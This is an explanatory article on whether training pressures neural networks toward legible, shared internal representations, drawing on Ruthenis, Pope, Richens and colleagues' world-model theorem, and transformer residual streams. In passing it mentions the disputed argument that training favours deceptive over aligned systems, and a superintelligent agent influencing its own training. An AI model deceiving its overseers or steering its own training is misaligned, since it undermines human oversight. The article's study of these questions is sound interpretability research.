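# Pressures on learned systems to develop legible, standardised internal representations

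## What a legible, standardised internal representation is

An internal representation is a state inside a system, such as a pattern of activity in a brain or a list of numbers in a neural network, that carries information about something and can stand in for it. It is legible if a reader can use it without relearning the code. It is standardised if many parts of the system write and read the same code, with the same meaning each time. Software engineers achieve both by agreeing on a file format and documenting it. Brains and trained networks have many components, meaning parts that each do a distinguishable job, even if there are no sharp boundaries between them. These components pass information to one another in codes that no designer chose. Researchers disagree about what those codes are like and whether the process that shapes the system pushes them towards a common format.

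### Shaping by small improvements

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. Gradient descent, the usual training method, begins with random weights and measures the network's error with a loss function L. It then calculates which small change to the weights would cut the error fastest, makes that change, and starts again:

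w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, ∇L(w) for the slope of the loss at the current weights, and η for the step size. In evolution, which has no slope to follow, random changes produce variants, and those that do well persist.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that evolving a network's weights by very small random mutations is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. Averaged over many independent runs, this kind of evolution matches plain gradient descent. The proof covers changes to the weights but not to the network's layout, so it only partly justifies arguments that treat brains and artificial networks alike.

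Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, relies on a looser similarity in *Value Formation*: both processes are greedy, making marginal improvements without foresight. "Selection pressure" here means the tendency of such a process to favour changes that improve performance. If a common format would help only after a thousand weight changes that each achieve nothing, neither process favours the first one. The format can still appear as a side effect of a change that helps in some other way.

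### Information, format and use

Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists don't agree on what counts as a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the different notions by four properties: whether a state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it.

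An internal state can carry information that is irrelevant to the task, hard to decode, or unused by the system. A rat's brain might register the texture of a maze's walls, which doesn't help the rat find the food. The signals leaving the retina contain what the brain needs to recognise an object, but they must pass through several more stages of processing before a simple decoder could identify it. By "simple", researchers usually mean linear, so the decoder multiplies each number in the state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A state can also be relevant and easy to decode but have no effect on what the system does.

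Usability depends on the reader. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone who has the key and can apply it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds the requirement that the state can be wrong. A network misrepresents two different inputs if it treats them as the same and therefore gives one of them the wrong label.

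Measuring how much information a system holds is easier than establishing the format of that information. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) defines R as the information that a network's internal states share with its environment beyond what its sensors currently supply. Formally, R = I(E; B | S), where E is the environment, B the internal "brain" states and S the sensors. R rose over the generations in evolved networks, though a single neuron could hold only part of a concept. Evolution can evidently give a system knowledge of its surroundings, but R doesn't indicate which components could use that knowledge.

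A format requires stable rules that the reader can use to turn messages into what they stand for. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* illustrates this with a customer who orders sculptures from an artist by number. The scheme works only if "1" always means the same sculpture. If there are too many sculptures to list, the order has to describe them piece by piece (how many figures, what expression on each face), and each piece of the message has to keep its meaning from one order to the next. An interface is the channel together with the format of what passes through it. The customer could use a different numbering with a second artist. Each pair would then have a consistent code, but there would be no common standard. A private code is one that only one writer and its own readers can use.

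### The residual stream

Most large language models are transformers, and a transformer has a channel that looks made for sharing. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then works on these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in:

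x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ)

where x_ℓ is the stream as it reaches layer ℓ and f_ℓ is whatever that layer computes. At any depth, then, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing of its own. What layer 3 writes is still there at layer 30, unless some layer in between cancels it.

Parts of a model can share the stream without encoding information in the same way. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while an attention head, the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another, often works with just 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate regions of the stream and never interact. *Talking Heads* found narrow channels in two language models, where some layers write features into small subspaces and later layers read them out. One such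 subspace in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has three dimensions. The architecture also doesn't give any direction in the stream a built-in meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

Room in the stream is scarce. By Elhage and colleagues' count, at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. It isn't obvious whether this scarcity favours a common code or many private ones. A common code saves room because a component can write a result once for many others to read, but overlaying private codes in the same dimensions also saves room.

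### Legible to which reader?

Whether a format is legible depends on who or what is reading it. The reader might be another component, a planner (a component that searches for actions to reach a stated target), or a person. Discussions often treat legibility to these readers as the same thing, but it can differ widely, as the example of an imaginary walking robot shows.

Suppose that dozens of the robot's leg reflexes write and read one code for the load on each joint. The format is thoroughly shared, but the planner can't use it because no connection runs from the reflexes to the planner. The engineers may not be able to understand it either. *Internal Interfaces* compares this sort of situation to a set of programs in a programming language that nobody has ever seen. The programs are gibberish until someone works out the language, but because the language is consistent, that person would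 then find all of them fairly easy to follow.

In a hypothetical version of the robot, a battery monitor sends its estimate only to the planner, in a code as scrambled as an encrypted file. The planner can decode the signal because it trained together with the monitor, but no other component can use it, and neither can the engineers. Gradient descent doesn't rule this out, because ordinary training lowers the loss whether or not a person could follow the planner's inputs.

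The robot's vision network might represent wall texture in a form that an engineer can read with a linear decoder, even though nothing downstream uses it. Real image classifiers come close to this. Baker and colleagues cite networks trained only to categorise objects, in which a linear decoder can recover an object's pose from the middle layers but not from the input or the output. This shows that the pose is available in those layers, but not that the classifier uses it.

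One format can also serve several readers at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds directions in the residual stream tied to words the model could say later. The method averages, over a thousand prompts, the effect of a small change to the stream on the model's present and later outputs. The J-space is the set of states that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. Anthropic gives the example of "France". Once that state is active in the J-space, the model can use it to produce the country's capital, currency or continent. Several operations can therefore use the same state, and a person can read it as a word. The model still produces fluent, grammatical text when its J-space is suppressed, so much of its processing must rely on something else. In roughly the first third of the layers,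 the J-lens output is mostly noise to human readers.

### The camper and the crunching sounds

*Value Formation* describes a deliberately simple agent that contains a planner, though real networks may not divide so neatly into parts. The agent has a world-model, a shared store of information about its environment, which Ruthenis pictures as a web of linked variables at every scale, including both "atom" and "spider". It also has heuristics, which some authors call "shards". These are learned rules that respond to certain situations with certain actions. Formally, a heuristic is a function h: M_s → A_s from some part of the world-model to some set of actions. Finally, the agent has a planner, which the paper calls "general-purpose search". The planner takes in the world-model and target values for some of its variables, and returns the actions that would bring those variables closest to their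 targets.

Ruthenis uses the example of a camper to explain what a heuristic leaves out. The camper is resting at night in an unfamiliar forest and hears a series of crunching sounds nearby. A heuristic fires, and the camper is suddenly alarmed, looks towards the noise and gets ready to fight, without necessarily understanding why. This knowledge is procedural, which means the camper has it only as a tendency to act, not as a statement that other components of the mind could use. The heuristic also serves an implicit goal, something like not letting a predator take the camper by surprise, though nothing in the camper's mind represents that goal.

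Afterwards the camper can recall that certain sounds came first, then the alarm, then an animal's attack, and conclude that the alarm was useful. "Beware of crunching sounds at night" is now explicit knowledge, which other components can look up, combine with other facts and use in planning. Before leaving home, the camper can decide not to pitch the tent by a waterfall, because the noise would drown out anything approaching. The camper can also teach the rule to a child who hasn't yet learned the alarm, or adapt it to places where nothing crunches. Ruthenis suggests an alien world where one has to attend to magnetic fields, or a conflict inside a bureaucracy, where subtle signs may also precede an attack. The heuristic alone allows none of this, because it fires only when its conditions hold.

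Stating the goal helps the camper even more. A camper trying to avoid an ambush will think to check for strange smells and movement in the tall grass, which the original rule didn't cover.

Some cases fall in between. The camper could imagine the forest vividly enough to set off the alarm, and so predict danger without knowing what the prediction is based on. Or the camper could adopt the rule "in a forest at night, trust your instincts", which is explicit but doesn't explain how those instincts work.

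The example makes explicitness look like putting things into words, because campers are people. A planner in an artificial system would need only a form that it could search over, and that form might mean nothing to a human reader. A commenter on *Value Formation* asked what separates an explicit world-model from one in which a cat-detecting circuit has a connection to an animal-detecting one. Ruthenis answers that the difference is whether the planner can access the knowledge, but concedes that this is close to circular, since the world-model becomes, by definition, whatever is accessible and consistently formatted. That is a defensible way to use the word, but it means that "the world-model has a consistent format" can no longer count as a discovery. The question to investigate is then how much of a system's knowledge is in the world-model.

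### The question and three views of it

Whether training favours legible, standardised representations is several questions. Do only the formats in common channels become shared, or also those inside each component? Must components model one another, that is, hold information about how other parts work, or can they use only one another's outputs? How many training steps, or how much computation while the system runs, does it take to turn a heuristic's procedural knowledge into something a planner can use?

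In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis argues that only the world-model and the channel through which heuristics coordinate come under pressure to standardise, while each heuristic's inner workings stay idiosyncratic. A rival view is that training makes all the parts readable to one another, because constantly changing circuits can develop together quickly only if each can use the others' outputs. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that conventional training produces neither result and tends to leave a network's concepts split into redundant pieces and tangled with unrelated ones, even when its outputs are correct.

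## The view that only shared channels come under pressure

Ruthenis expects training to standardise what passes between an agent's components, but not the components themselves. He makes the general argument about messages in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* and the case about heuristics in *Value Formation*. Both essays rely on reasoning, not experiments.

### Messages with stable meanings

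The argument starts from the customer and the artist, whose orders work only if each message keeps its meaning. The artist has to reply with a request for one particular bundle of resources, so each side needs what Ruthenis calls an interpreter, a fixed procedure that maps an incoming message to one of the receiver's possible actions.

Suppose that every sculpture shows three people, each with one of ten expressions and one of ten heights. That makes 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, possible sculptures, so numbering them would require both sides to hold the same million-entry list. A piece-by-piece description needs only 23 agreed terms (three positions, ten expressions and ten heights), and it works for sculptures that nobody has ordered before. Ruthenis infers that when there are many options and they are built from parts, the messages will probably have parts too.

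Training can make components of a neural network agree on a code without any negotiation. If the component that writes a signal changes its code and the component that reads it doesn't, the second component responds to the wrong information, the loss rises, and later updates push the pair back into agreement. This is enough to give each pair of cooperating components a stable code, but Ruthenis needs another reason to expect a format that many components share.

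He also assumes that a trained system has distinct components. One commenter on *Internal Interfaces* doubted this, having spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, a storage engine for the MySQL database. A single function there has more than 1,500 lines, refers to hundreds of variables and runs in the inner loop of almost every query. The commenter attributed its shape to 20 years of optimisation, in which the easiest fix was usually to reuse whatever variable was at hand. Gradient descent might likewise connect a unit to any other unit that carries useful information. Another commenter replied that the function's own comments divide it into five phases, and that the conditions in question combine only a handful of the hundreds of variables. The reply seems fair about this function. But programmers have to read their own code, which keeps some order in it, and gradient descent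 has no such constraint, so a trained network could well become more tangled than the database.

### A pooled world-model and a channel for conflicts

One reason for a widely shared structure is better prediction. Ruthenis pictures each heuristic, early in training, learning only the piece of the world that it needs. A cat-detecting circuit learns what cats look like and a mouse-detecting circuit learns about mice, with no common record of what animals look like. But cats affect where mice are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a scratching sound makes a mouse 60% likely, and that the presence of a cat cuts the odds of a mouse to a quarter of what they were. If a cat is present, a mouse detector that can draw on the cat detector would lower its estimate to about 27%, while one working alone would stay at 60%. Ruthenis thinks that everything correlates with everything else, so he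 expects such gains throughout the agent and concludes that it will converge on one explicit world-model.

His earlier essay, *Convergence Towards World-Models*, gives a reason for that model to keep growing. If an agent's reward depends on something several causal steps away from anything it can act on directly, the effect of its action passes through each intermediate variable, and other causes interfere at every step. The best action depends on the state of those causes too, so the agent has to track more of the world as the target gets further away. Feedback from training also carries information about how the world works, because crediting the right action requires some real connection between observation, action and reward. An agent could therefore absorb a good deal about its surroundings before it had anything worth calling a world-model.

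The other shared structure resolves conflicts between heuristics. Suppose one heuristic pulls an animal towards food and another pulls it away from a noise beside the food. If both act, each interferes with the other. Ruthenis proposes a common channel to which every heuristic writes its activation strength, and some function of the channel's state determines what the agent does. The strengths share one scale, but their ranges can differ, so a heuristic whose strength runs from 0 to 10 always loses to one whose strength runs from 30 to 500. The channel also lets heuristics chain together. If one heuristic already detects certain features, another that should respond to some of them can learn to fire when the first does, which is easier than learning to detect those features from scratch.

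This shared format carries little information. A strength of 40 indicates that a heuristic is active, but not what triggered it or what its action would achieve. Ruthenis allows that the function reading the channel could be very elaborate, even a sort of negotiation between heuristics. A commenter on *Internal Interfaces*, thinking about how walking works, wondered instead whether a separate channel exists at all. Each muscle might have something like a lock in a computer program, so that a second movement can't use a muscle that is already taken. Or the first heuristic might write its movement into the world-model as a prediction, and the second heuristic's movement would then be inconsistent with it. In that case, the world-model may be the only shared structure.

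### Why the insides stay private

On this view, the rest of a heuristic can stay as training happened to build it. One version of a heuristic might contain a tidy statement of its purpose while another consists of many special cases. If both recommend the same actions with the same strengths in every situation, the agent behaves identically with either, so the loss is identical and would not move gradient descent towards the tidy version. Ruthenis accepts that heuristics need coordination, but writes that "no part of the system needs to model any other part".

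A commenter on *Value Formation* objected that heuristics should share some formatting because they all take in part of the world-model and return actions. Ruthenis agrees about the inputs and outputs, but denies that anyone could find the part of one heuristic that holds its aim and then find the same part in the next. Nor could heuristics form alliances by inspecting one another's aims while the agent runs. Training can wire two heuristics to fire together or inhibit each other, but that requires only a connection between them. Critics suggest that reusing machinery and training on self-prediction could create further pressure.

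*Internal Interfaces* lists seven channels that an agent of this kind might contain:

| Channel | What passes along it | Format Ruthenis expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World-model to heuristics | The context that sets each heuristic off | Inconsistent, because each heuristic learns its own way of reading |
| Heuristics to one another | How strongly each is activated | Shared, through the coordination channel |
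| Coordination channel to planner | A summary of the heuristics' activity | Taken over from the existing channel |
| World-model to planner | The knowledge that the planner searches | Consistent |
| Planner to world-model | New abstractions and new heuristics | Consistent, since the planner edits the common store |
| Planner to its own later runs | Earlier thoughts and plans | Readable later, but perhaps hard for people to decode |
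| Outside world to the agent's decisions | Everything the world-model contains | Consistent throughout |

The planner appears in four of the seven rows, and Ruthenis expects one planner rather than many. The reason given in *Convergence Towards World-Models* is that connecting every heuristic to a single general search procedure takes less memory than copying the procedure into each one.

The world-model can have a consistent format while the heuristics read it inconsistently, if it uses one code and each heuristic draws on that code in its own way. One heuristic for running away might respond to a single variable for "large animal nearby", while another combines forty low-level variables into its own measure of the same thing. Ruthenis wavers on this point, though, since in the discussion of *Value Formation* he grants that heuristics have a common input format. A commenter on *Internal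 Interfaces* added that if two components already exchange messages, a third would probably find it easier to learn a similar code than to develop a new one that the others would also have to learn. The different ways of reading might then be left over from early training, when heuristics formed before there was a shared world-model to read.

### Two ways to reach the hidden knowledge

Once the agent has a planner, the heuristics' private representations become a problem. The planner can search only over what the world-model contains, and most of the information encoded in the heuristics isn't there. It receives a heuristic's warning without the reason for it. Training could bypass the heuristics and point the planner directly at the reward, but the agent would lose all the information they encode and perform worse, and a greedy training process doesn't make changes that lower performance.

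Ruthenis sees two other routes. Training can make the heuristics legible one at a time, through many small updates to each, or it can improve the planner's ability to work out from the outside what the heuristics do. Such a planner would track when each heuristic fires and which ones suppress each other, and run imagined situations through them to see how they respond. It would then write its findings into the world-model. Ruthenis thinks improving the planner is plausibly faster.

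A simple sum shows what this judgement depends on. Let N be the number of heuristics and c the number of training steps it takes to make one of them legible. Let R be the number of steps it takes to turn the planner into a competent reverse-engineer. Finally, let r be the computation that the planner then spends on each heuristic, converted into an equivalent number of training steps. Improving the planner is cheaper when

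R + N·r < N·c

which, if r is smaller than c, means N > R / (c − r). The figures below are invented, purely as an illustration, with c = 1,000, R = 200,000 and r = 200.

| Number of heuristics | Cost of making each legible | Cost of a better planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100,000 | 220,000 |
| 250 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |

The balance flips at 250 heuristics. If r rises to 900, it flips at 2,000, and if r reaches 1,000, it never flips. The calculation also uses Ruthenis's assumption that every heuristic needs separate work. A single change that made dozens of them legible at once would lower c, and the balance would flip at a higher number.

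By Ruthenis's own account, however, training makes whichever small change helps most now, rather than comparing totals. Suppose each heuristic's hidden knowledge is worth one unit of performance once the planner can use it, partial progress brings a proportional gain, and r is negligible. A step spent on one heuristic then gains 1/1,000 of a unit, and a step spent on the planner gains N/200,000, which is larger once there are more than 200 heuristics. So far, this roughly matches the result of comparing totals.

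But if the planner recovers nothing until it has had half of its 200,000 steps, the early steps gain nothing, and a greedy process works through the heuristics one by one, even if there are 10,000 of them. The heuristics could also differ in value. If one in a thousand is worth 50 units and the others one each, a step on a valuable heuristic gains 0.05 and a step on the planner only about 0.005. Training would encode the valuable heuristics first and leave the rest to the planner. This mixture seems at least as likely as either pure outcome, and Ruthenis doesn't consider it.

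Ruthenis supports "faster" by analogy with the claim that training favours deceptive systems over aligned ones. That claim is disputed, and the commenter who questioned him about formats called the usual reasoning for it vague. Ruthenis concedes that the comparison depends on the training scheme. Long training episodes, or networks that chain many passes together, let the planner get more done between updates to the weights, which in effect lowers r. Short episodes would raise it. If the weights are frozen and the planner can't store its findings, it has to repeat the work in every episode, so r recurs while c is a one-off. He still expects reverse-engineering to win at some point, and in the sum above it does as long as r stays below c.

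He also acknowledges the larger gap. His list of results still to prove includes the claim that heuristics aren't under pressure to become internally intelligible. He also asks whether agents might form other consistently formatted structures that he has missed, and says that even one more could change his account a lot.

The claim also applies to only one stage of training. Ruthenis expects training to make the heuristics slightly more legible as the planner takes over more of the agent's decisions. He thinks unlimited training would turn them into passive, readable pieces of the world-model, but that the agent would become superintelligent and able to influence its own training long before then. This makes the view hard to test, because legible heuristics in an advanced system wouldn't refute it unless someone could also establish which stage the system had reached.

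### Is the world-model more than a web of links?

A private connection would give the mouse detector the output it needs from the cat detector, so better prediction doesn't require a common format. This strengthens the commenter's question about a cat detector wired to an animal detector. Ruthenis's reply about the planner's access is nearly circular.

The reply identifies a difference researchers could look for. A connection from "cat" to "animal" supports one inference in one direction, whereas a planner has to take almost any variable as its target and combine it with almost any other, including in combinations that never came up in training. Working out how to keep the cat away from the mouse cage while its owner is on holiday requires facts about cats, cages and holidays in a form that one search can handle, which private links wouldn't provide. So the case for a common format depends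 more on the planner than on the pooling, and it is weaker for systems without a general planner.

A separate reason to favour a common store, though a limited one, is that it can require fewer connections. If every pair of 100 detectors needs a private link in each direction, that takes 9,900 links, each with a code to learn, whereas a common store takes 100 connections in and 100 out. But if each detector benefits from only two others, 200 private links are enough, and the common store no longer requires fewer connections.

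Ruthenis lists convergence on a single, unified world-model as another claim that needs proof. He suggests starting from the "crud factor", a statistical term for the tendency of everything to correlate a little with everything else. But small correlations bring small gains, so a greedy process might never collect them. He also notes a tension with another of his assumptions. Heuristics are a meaningful unit only if the environment contains fairly isolated contexts, such as a game of chess, which the agent can handle without consulting the rest of what it knows. The more isolated these contexts are, the less the agent gains from pooling its knowledge across them. He thinks the two ideas are compatible, because inferring the state of the world and choosing actions within it are different processes.

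The same commenter raised another objection, based on introspection. People often can't tell why they think someone is mad at them, just as they can't always tell why they acted as they did. The commenter took this as weak evidence that the human world-model is only about as consistently formatted as human heuristics. Ruthenis answers that imagining a concrete scene triggers heuristics as well as the world-model, and that the heuristics produce the opaque part of the prediction. That could be true of people, but if every opaque prediction is attributed to heuristics, no report of this kind could count as evidence against Ruthenis's view.

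### What the 2025 theorem proves

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This looks at first like the missing proof. The conference version is titled *General agents need world models*.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities stay fixed, the agent always sees the current state, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then moving directly to another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem applies to an agent with a failure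 rate of at most δ, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between two alternatives. Imagine a robot with a lever that opens a door some unknown fraction of the time. Its goal is either to press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pulls, or to press a red button and then have it open more than k times. An ideal robot presses the button that goes with the likelier outcome. If the lever works 70% of the time, "more than six" has a 65% chance and "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so the robot presses red when k is six and green when k is seven. An observer who sees only the buttons can place the lever's reliability at about 0.7, and longer goals with more pulls give a finer estimate. For an estimate P̂ of the true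 probability P, Richens and colleagues show that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With δ = 0.2 and a depth of 101, this determines a transition probability of 0.2 to within about 0.063. Raising the depth to 401 halves the margin to about 0.032. For a transition probability of 0.001, the margin at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so a capable agent can still have poor estimates of how likely rare events are.

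The requirement comes from goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody could recover even part of the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect at goals concerning only the next state. This fits Ruthenis's argument that reaching more distant targets requires more knowledge of the world, and it suggests that simple reflexes may require none.

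In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the theorem's conditions were stricter than necessary. Every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about δ. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to agents that can't fully see their state, provided that δ is below one half. A further version, for agents that don't randomise, needs only goals with two alternatives. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which shows how little "containing a world model" can involve. In that case, an optimal agent can move at random after its first action, so all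 the recoverable knowledge lies in that first choice. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and notes that it depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. An agent with goals about its own observations could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

The theorem does not establish the format of an agent's internal representations, because the recovery procedure uses only the agent's policy, meaning which action it takes for each goal and history. Two robots could make the same choice in every case even if one consults a single table of probabilities shared by all its components and the other has a separate circuit for every goal, each with its own estimates in its own code. The procedure would return the same world model for both. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that a model exists in the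 policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The theorem therefore supports Ruthenis's claim that capable agents know a lot about their surroundings, but it neither supports nor undermines his claims about pooling and consistent formats.

The recovered model also contains less than the one Ruthenis describes. He pictures a causal graph whose variables range from atoms to spiders, whereas Richens and colleagues recover a table of probabilities for moving between whole states. They point out that such a table almost never determines which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, and that an agent can perform optimally across goals without knowing this. An agent could satisfy the theorem without having any separate concept of a spider for its other components to look up.

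## The view that training makes all parts readable to one another

An agent's choices don't determine the format of its knowledge, so an argument for a common format has to start from how training builds the agent. Quintin Pope, who researches the interpretability of machine-learning models, made such an argument in the discussion of his 2021 essay *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*. The essay starts from James Olds and Peter Milner's 1953 finding that electrically stimulating certain regions of a rat's brain was rewarding and changed the rat's behaviour. The technique has since worked in every vertebrate tested, although the electrodes Olds and Milner used were much larger than the circuits they stimulated and brains had not evolved to make the technique work. Pope infers that designs that perform well and that people can interpret must be fairly easy to find.

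A commenter doubted that this applies to artificial networks, arguing that brains need redundancy to survive blows and parasites, whereas training compresses a network. The commenter compared this to writing the shortest possible program for a task, which nobody could then change without redesigning all of it. Pope agreed about the program but argued that a network this hard to change would barely learn, because training constantly changes every part of it. He concluded that circuits must be able to interpret one another's representations, or they couldn't develop together quickly. He also suggested that this is a major reason why larger networks learn faster than small ones.

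### Circuits that change together

A simple calculation shows the training difficulty behind Pope's brief argument. Gradient descent calculates the change to each weight as if the others were fixed, then changes them all at once. Suppose that 50 components in a row each multiply a signal by 1, and that one update raises every multiplier to 1.01. Adding up the separate effects of these changes predicts a 50% stronger signal, but the actual increase is 64%, because each component acts on a signal that the earlier ones have already altered. A component that tolerates modest shifts in its input can keep improving through such updates, while training has to keep retuning one that depends on exact values.

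If the multipliers rise only to 1.001, the expected gain is 5% and the actual gain is 5.1%. Slow training therefore causes little trouble, so the argument depends heavily on training being quick. Gradient descent doesn't optimise for fast learning, but it might indirectly favour compatible components if those that learn faster take over a job before the others get good at it.

The number of readers matters too. A change to a cat detector's code might improve performance by 1 unit on its own but reduce it by 0.3 units for each component that reads the old code. With two readers, the net gain is 0.4 and training makes the change, but with four, the net loss is 0.2 and a greedy process does not. Improvements that preserve the meaning of the output, such as recognising kittens as well, avoid this problem and help every reader. So training should make widely read codes stable, and this much of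 Pope's argument looks right. But training can change a code more easily when it has only one reader, and no component outside a circuit reads the circuit's inner workings.

Making one component readable to another may also take a lot of training. johnswentworth (2023), in *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, suggests that the parts of an untrained network are nearly isolated. To carry information between distant parts, training has to adjust every part along the path, so longer paths take more work. The resulting channels should be about as small as the task allows. If so, each component would receive the few outputs it needs, and nothing in training would push the network to make the rest available to it.

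Erik Jenner objected in the comments that a random network whose layers all have the same width can be fully invertible, which means it loses no information. Jenner suggested that such a network instead lacks information in an easily usable form, and johnswentworth agreed that this was probably right for neural networks. Another commenter, MadHatter, pointed out that an untrained transformer attends almost evenly to all earlier tokens, so a small change at one point affects nearly everything downstream. Connecting the parts of a transformer is therefore easy. The remaining difficulty is learning to read what arrives, and a common code could reduce it.

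### Embeddings and noise

Pope cites *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* as evidence, which located neurons tied to facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" and showed that changing their activity could partly suppress or amplify the fact. He notes that when a feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer layer that works on each token separately) pushes the model towards a certain word, it represents that word by its input embedding, the vector the model assigns to the word when reading it. Pope argues that this would be very surprising if the network were simply optimised for the shortest encoding, but expected if many parts had to read the result.

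Part of the match has a simpler explanation. Many transformers, including GPT-2 and Google's BERT, use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score the possible outputs. A token's score is then roughly e_t · x, where x is the final state of the residual stream and e_t is the token's embedding. Adding α·e_t to the stream raises that score by α|e_t|². Because a layer that writes in the embedding's direction affects the output directly, training could favour this code even if no other component read it. The finding is still evidence against a fully private code, since a layer could have used one if later layers translated it.

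Pope made the point about noise in reply to the claim that only brains have to be robust. Training often adds randomness to a network's internal states, and does so far more often than animals suffer blows to the head. Dropout, a common method, switches off a random selection of neurons on each training input, so no part of the network that reads them can rely on any single neuron.

Yet Pope's own essay calls dropout very bad for interpretability. If dropout silences 10% of the neurons at a time, a network that kept "tree" in one neuron would lose the concept on a tenth of its inputs. If three neurons carry it, the concept is lost only when all three are silenced together, about once in 1,000 inputs (0.1³). The two claims are compatible because this redundancy gives a component that adds up the three neurons a more reliable signal, even though it makes the concept harder for a person to find.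 But redundancy protects a private code just as well as a shared one, so noise doesn't favour a shared code.

Pope also notes in the essay that connections are much sparser in brains than in most artificial networks, and thinks this forces brains to keep concepts in fewer places. Suppose 50 neurons use the concept of a tree. They need 150 connections if three neurons encode it, but only 50 if one does. When connections are limited, the neurons that use a concept therefore create pressure to encode it compactly. Ordinary training doesn't penalise connections, so Pope suggests adding a penalty.

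### Objections to private interiors

The commenter who questioned Ruthenis about formats in the discussion of *Value Formation* gave several reasons to doubt that the internals of heuristics would stay private.

The first involves an agent that learns by predicting its own future, including some of its own internal activations. Suppose it is in a grocery store and plans to walk straight out, but a heuristic will make it stop and stare at the donuts. If it doesn't foresee this, its prediction is wrong, so training should teach it when its heuristics fire. Ruthenis replies that training would produce a separate process that models the heuristics from their outward behaviour, and that the heuristics themselves would be no more legible than before.

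A later comment in the same discussion suggests an answer to that reply, which is that prediction error also falls if the heuristic becomes easier to predict. Suppose a heuristic has activation a = 0.9, the prediction is p = 0.3 and the loss is (a − p)². The gradients of the loss with respect to a and p are 1.2 and −1.2. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.42 and the activation falls to 0.78, so training changes the heuristic as much as the predictor, unless the designers block updates from reaching the heuristic. The commenter thought this would push heuristics towards a uniform encoding. That seems too strong, because the easiest heuristic to predict is one that always fires at the same strength, and its internal workings could still be tangled. Researchers have since tested this pressure directly by training networks to predict their own activations.

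The same comment questions why heuristics should be black boxes to the planner when the world-model can run them while it simulates the future. For example, the agent can set "dog nearby" to true and compute how strongly each heuristic would respond. Ruthenis's account already includes such trials as one way for the planner to reverse-engineer heuristics. They are slow because each trial reveals only one response. A heuristic that depends on 20 yes-or-no variables has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a planner that could read the rule "fire if it is dark and the animal is large" wouldn't have to try any of them.

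Ruthenis can answer the objection from shared inputs and outputs more easily, since he accepts that the format is shared and denies only that it makes the interiors readable. He compares the format to an API, the set of rules by which one program calls another. A function that converts temperatures and one that calculates tax can both take and return a number, so any program can call either, but their shared type doesn't show what they do. The type that the heuristics share is also loose, since each heuristic has its own part of the world-model as input and its own set of actions as output.

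Reuse is a more serious challenge. The commenter argues that if training favours simpler networks, a network shouldn't have five heuristics that each compute, in slightly different ways, whether the other side of the room is reachable, or separate routines for grabbing the cup in its juice and milk heuristics. A single grabbing routine shared by several heuristics needs an interface, and the commenter expects a general interface for coordinating movement to emerge. The commenter guesses that such interfaces eventually generalise into the planner itself.

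Ruthenis agrees that heuristics may reuse one another's machinery, but thinks the connections between them would be as ad hoc as their internal workings. Training could connect the juice heuristic to the grabbing routine, but the juice heuristic couldn't locate and use another heuristic's result by itself while the agent is running.

This reply overlooks that reuse can move parts of a heuristic's interior outside it. Grabbing used to be internal to the juice heuristic. When the milk heuristic uses it too, grabbing becomes a separate component whose output at least two others can read. If the same happens to judging distances and recognising containers, little remains private to the juice heuristic except the connections between these routines. So even if Ruthenis is right that nothing pushes interiors to become readable, they could still shrink to almost nothing.

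How much a network reuses circuits depends on what reuse saves. In a hypothetical example, five private circuits of 200 weights each use 1,000 weights, while one shared circuit with five connections of 10 weights each uses 250. But gradient descent doesn't take the number of weights into account unless the designers add a penalty for them. Replacing an existing private circuit with the shared one also loses any adaptations to its own task. In the comments on his essay, johnswentworth adds that if a network starts out densely connected, a part that does the same thing in many contexts is hard to build and will appear only if similar situations keep recurring across those contexts.

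### Counting the settings an interface allows

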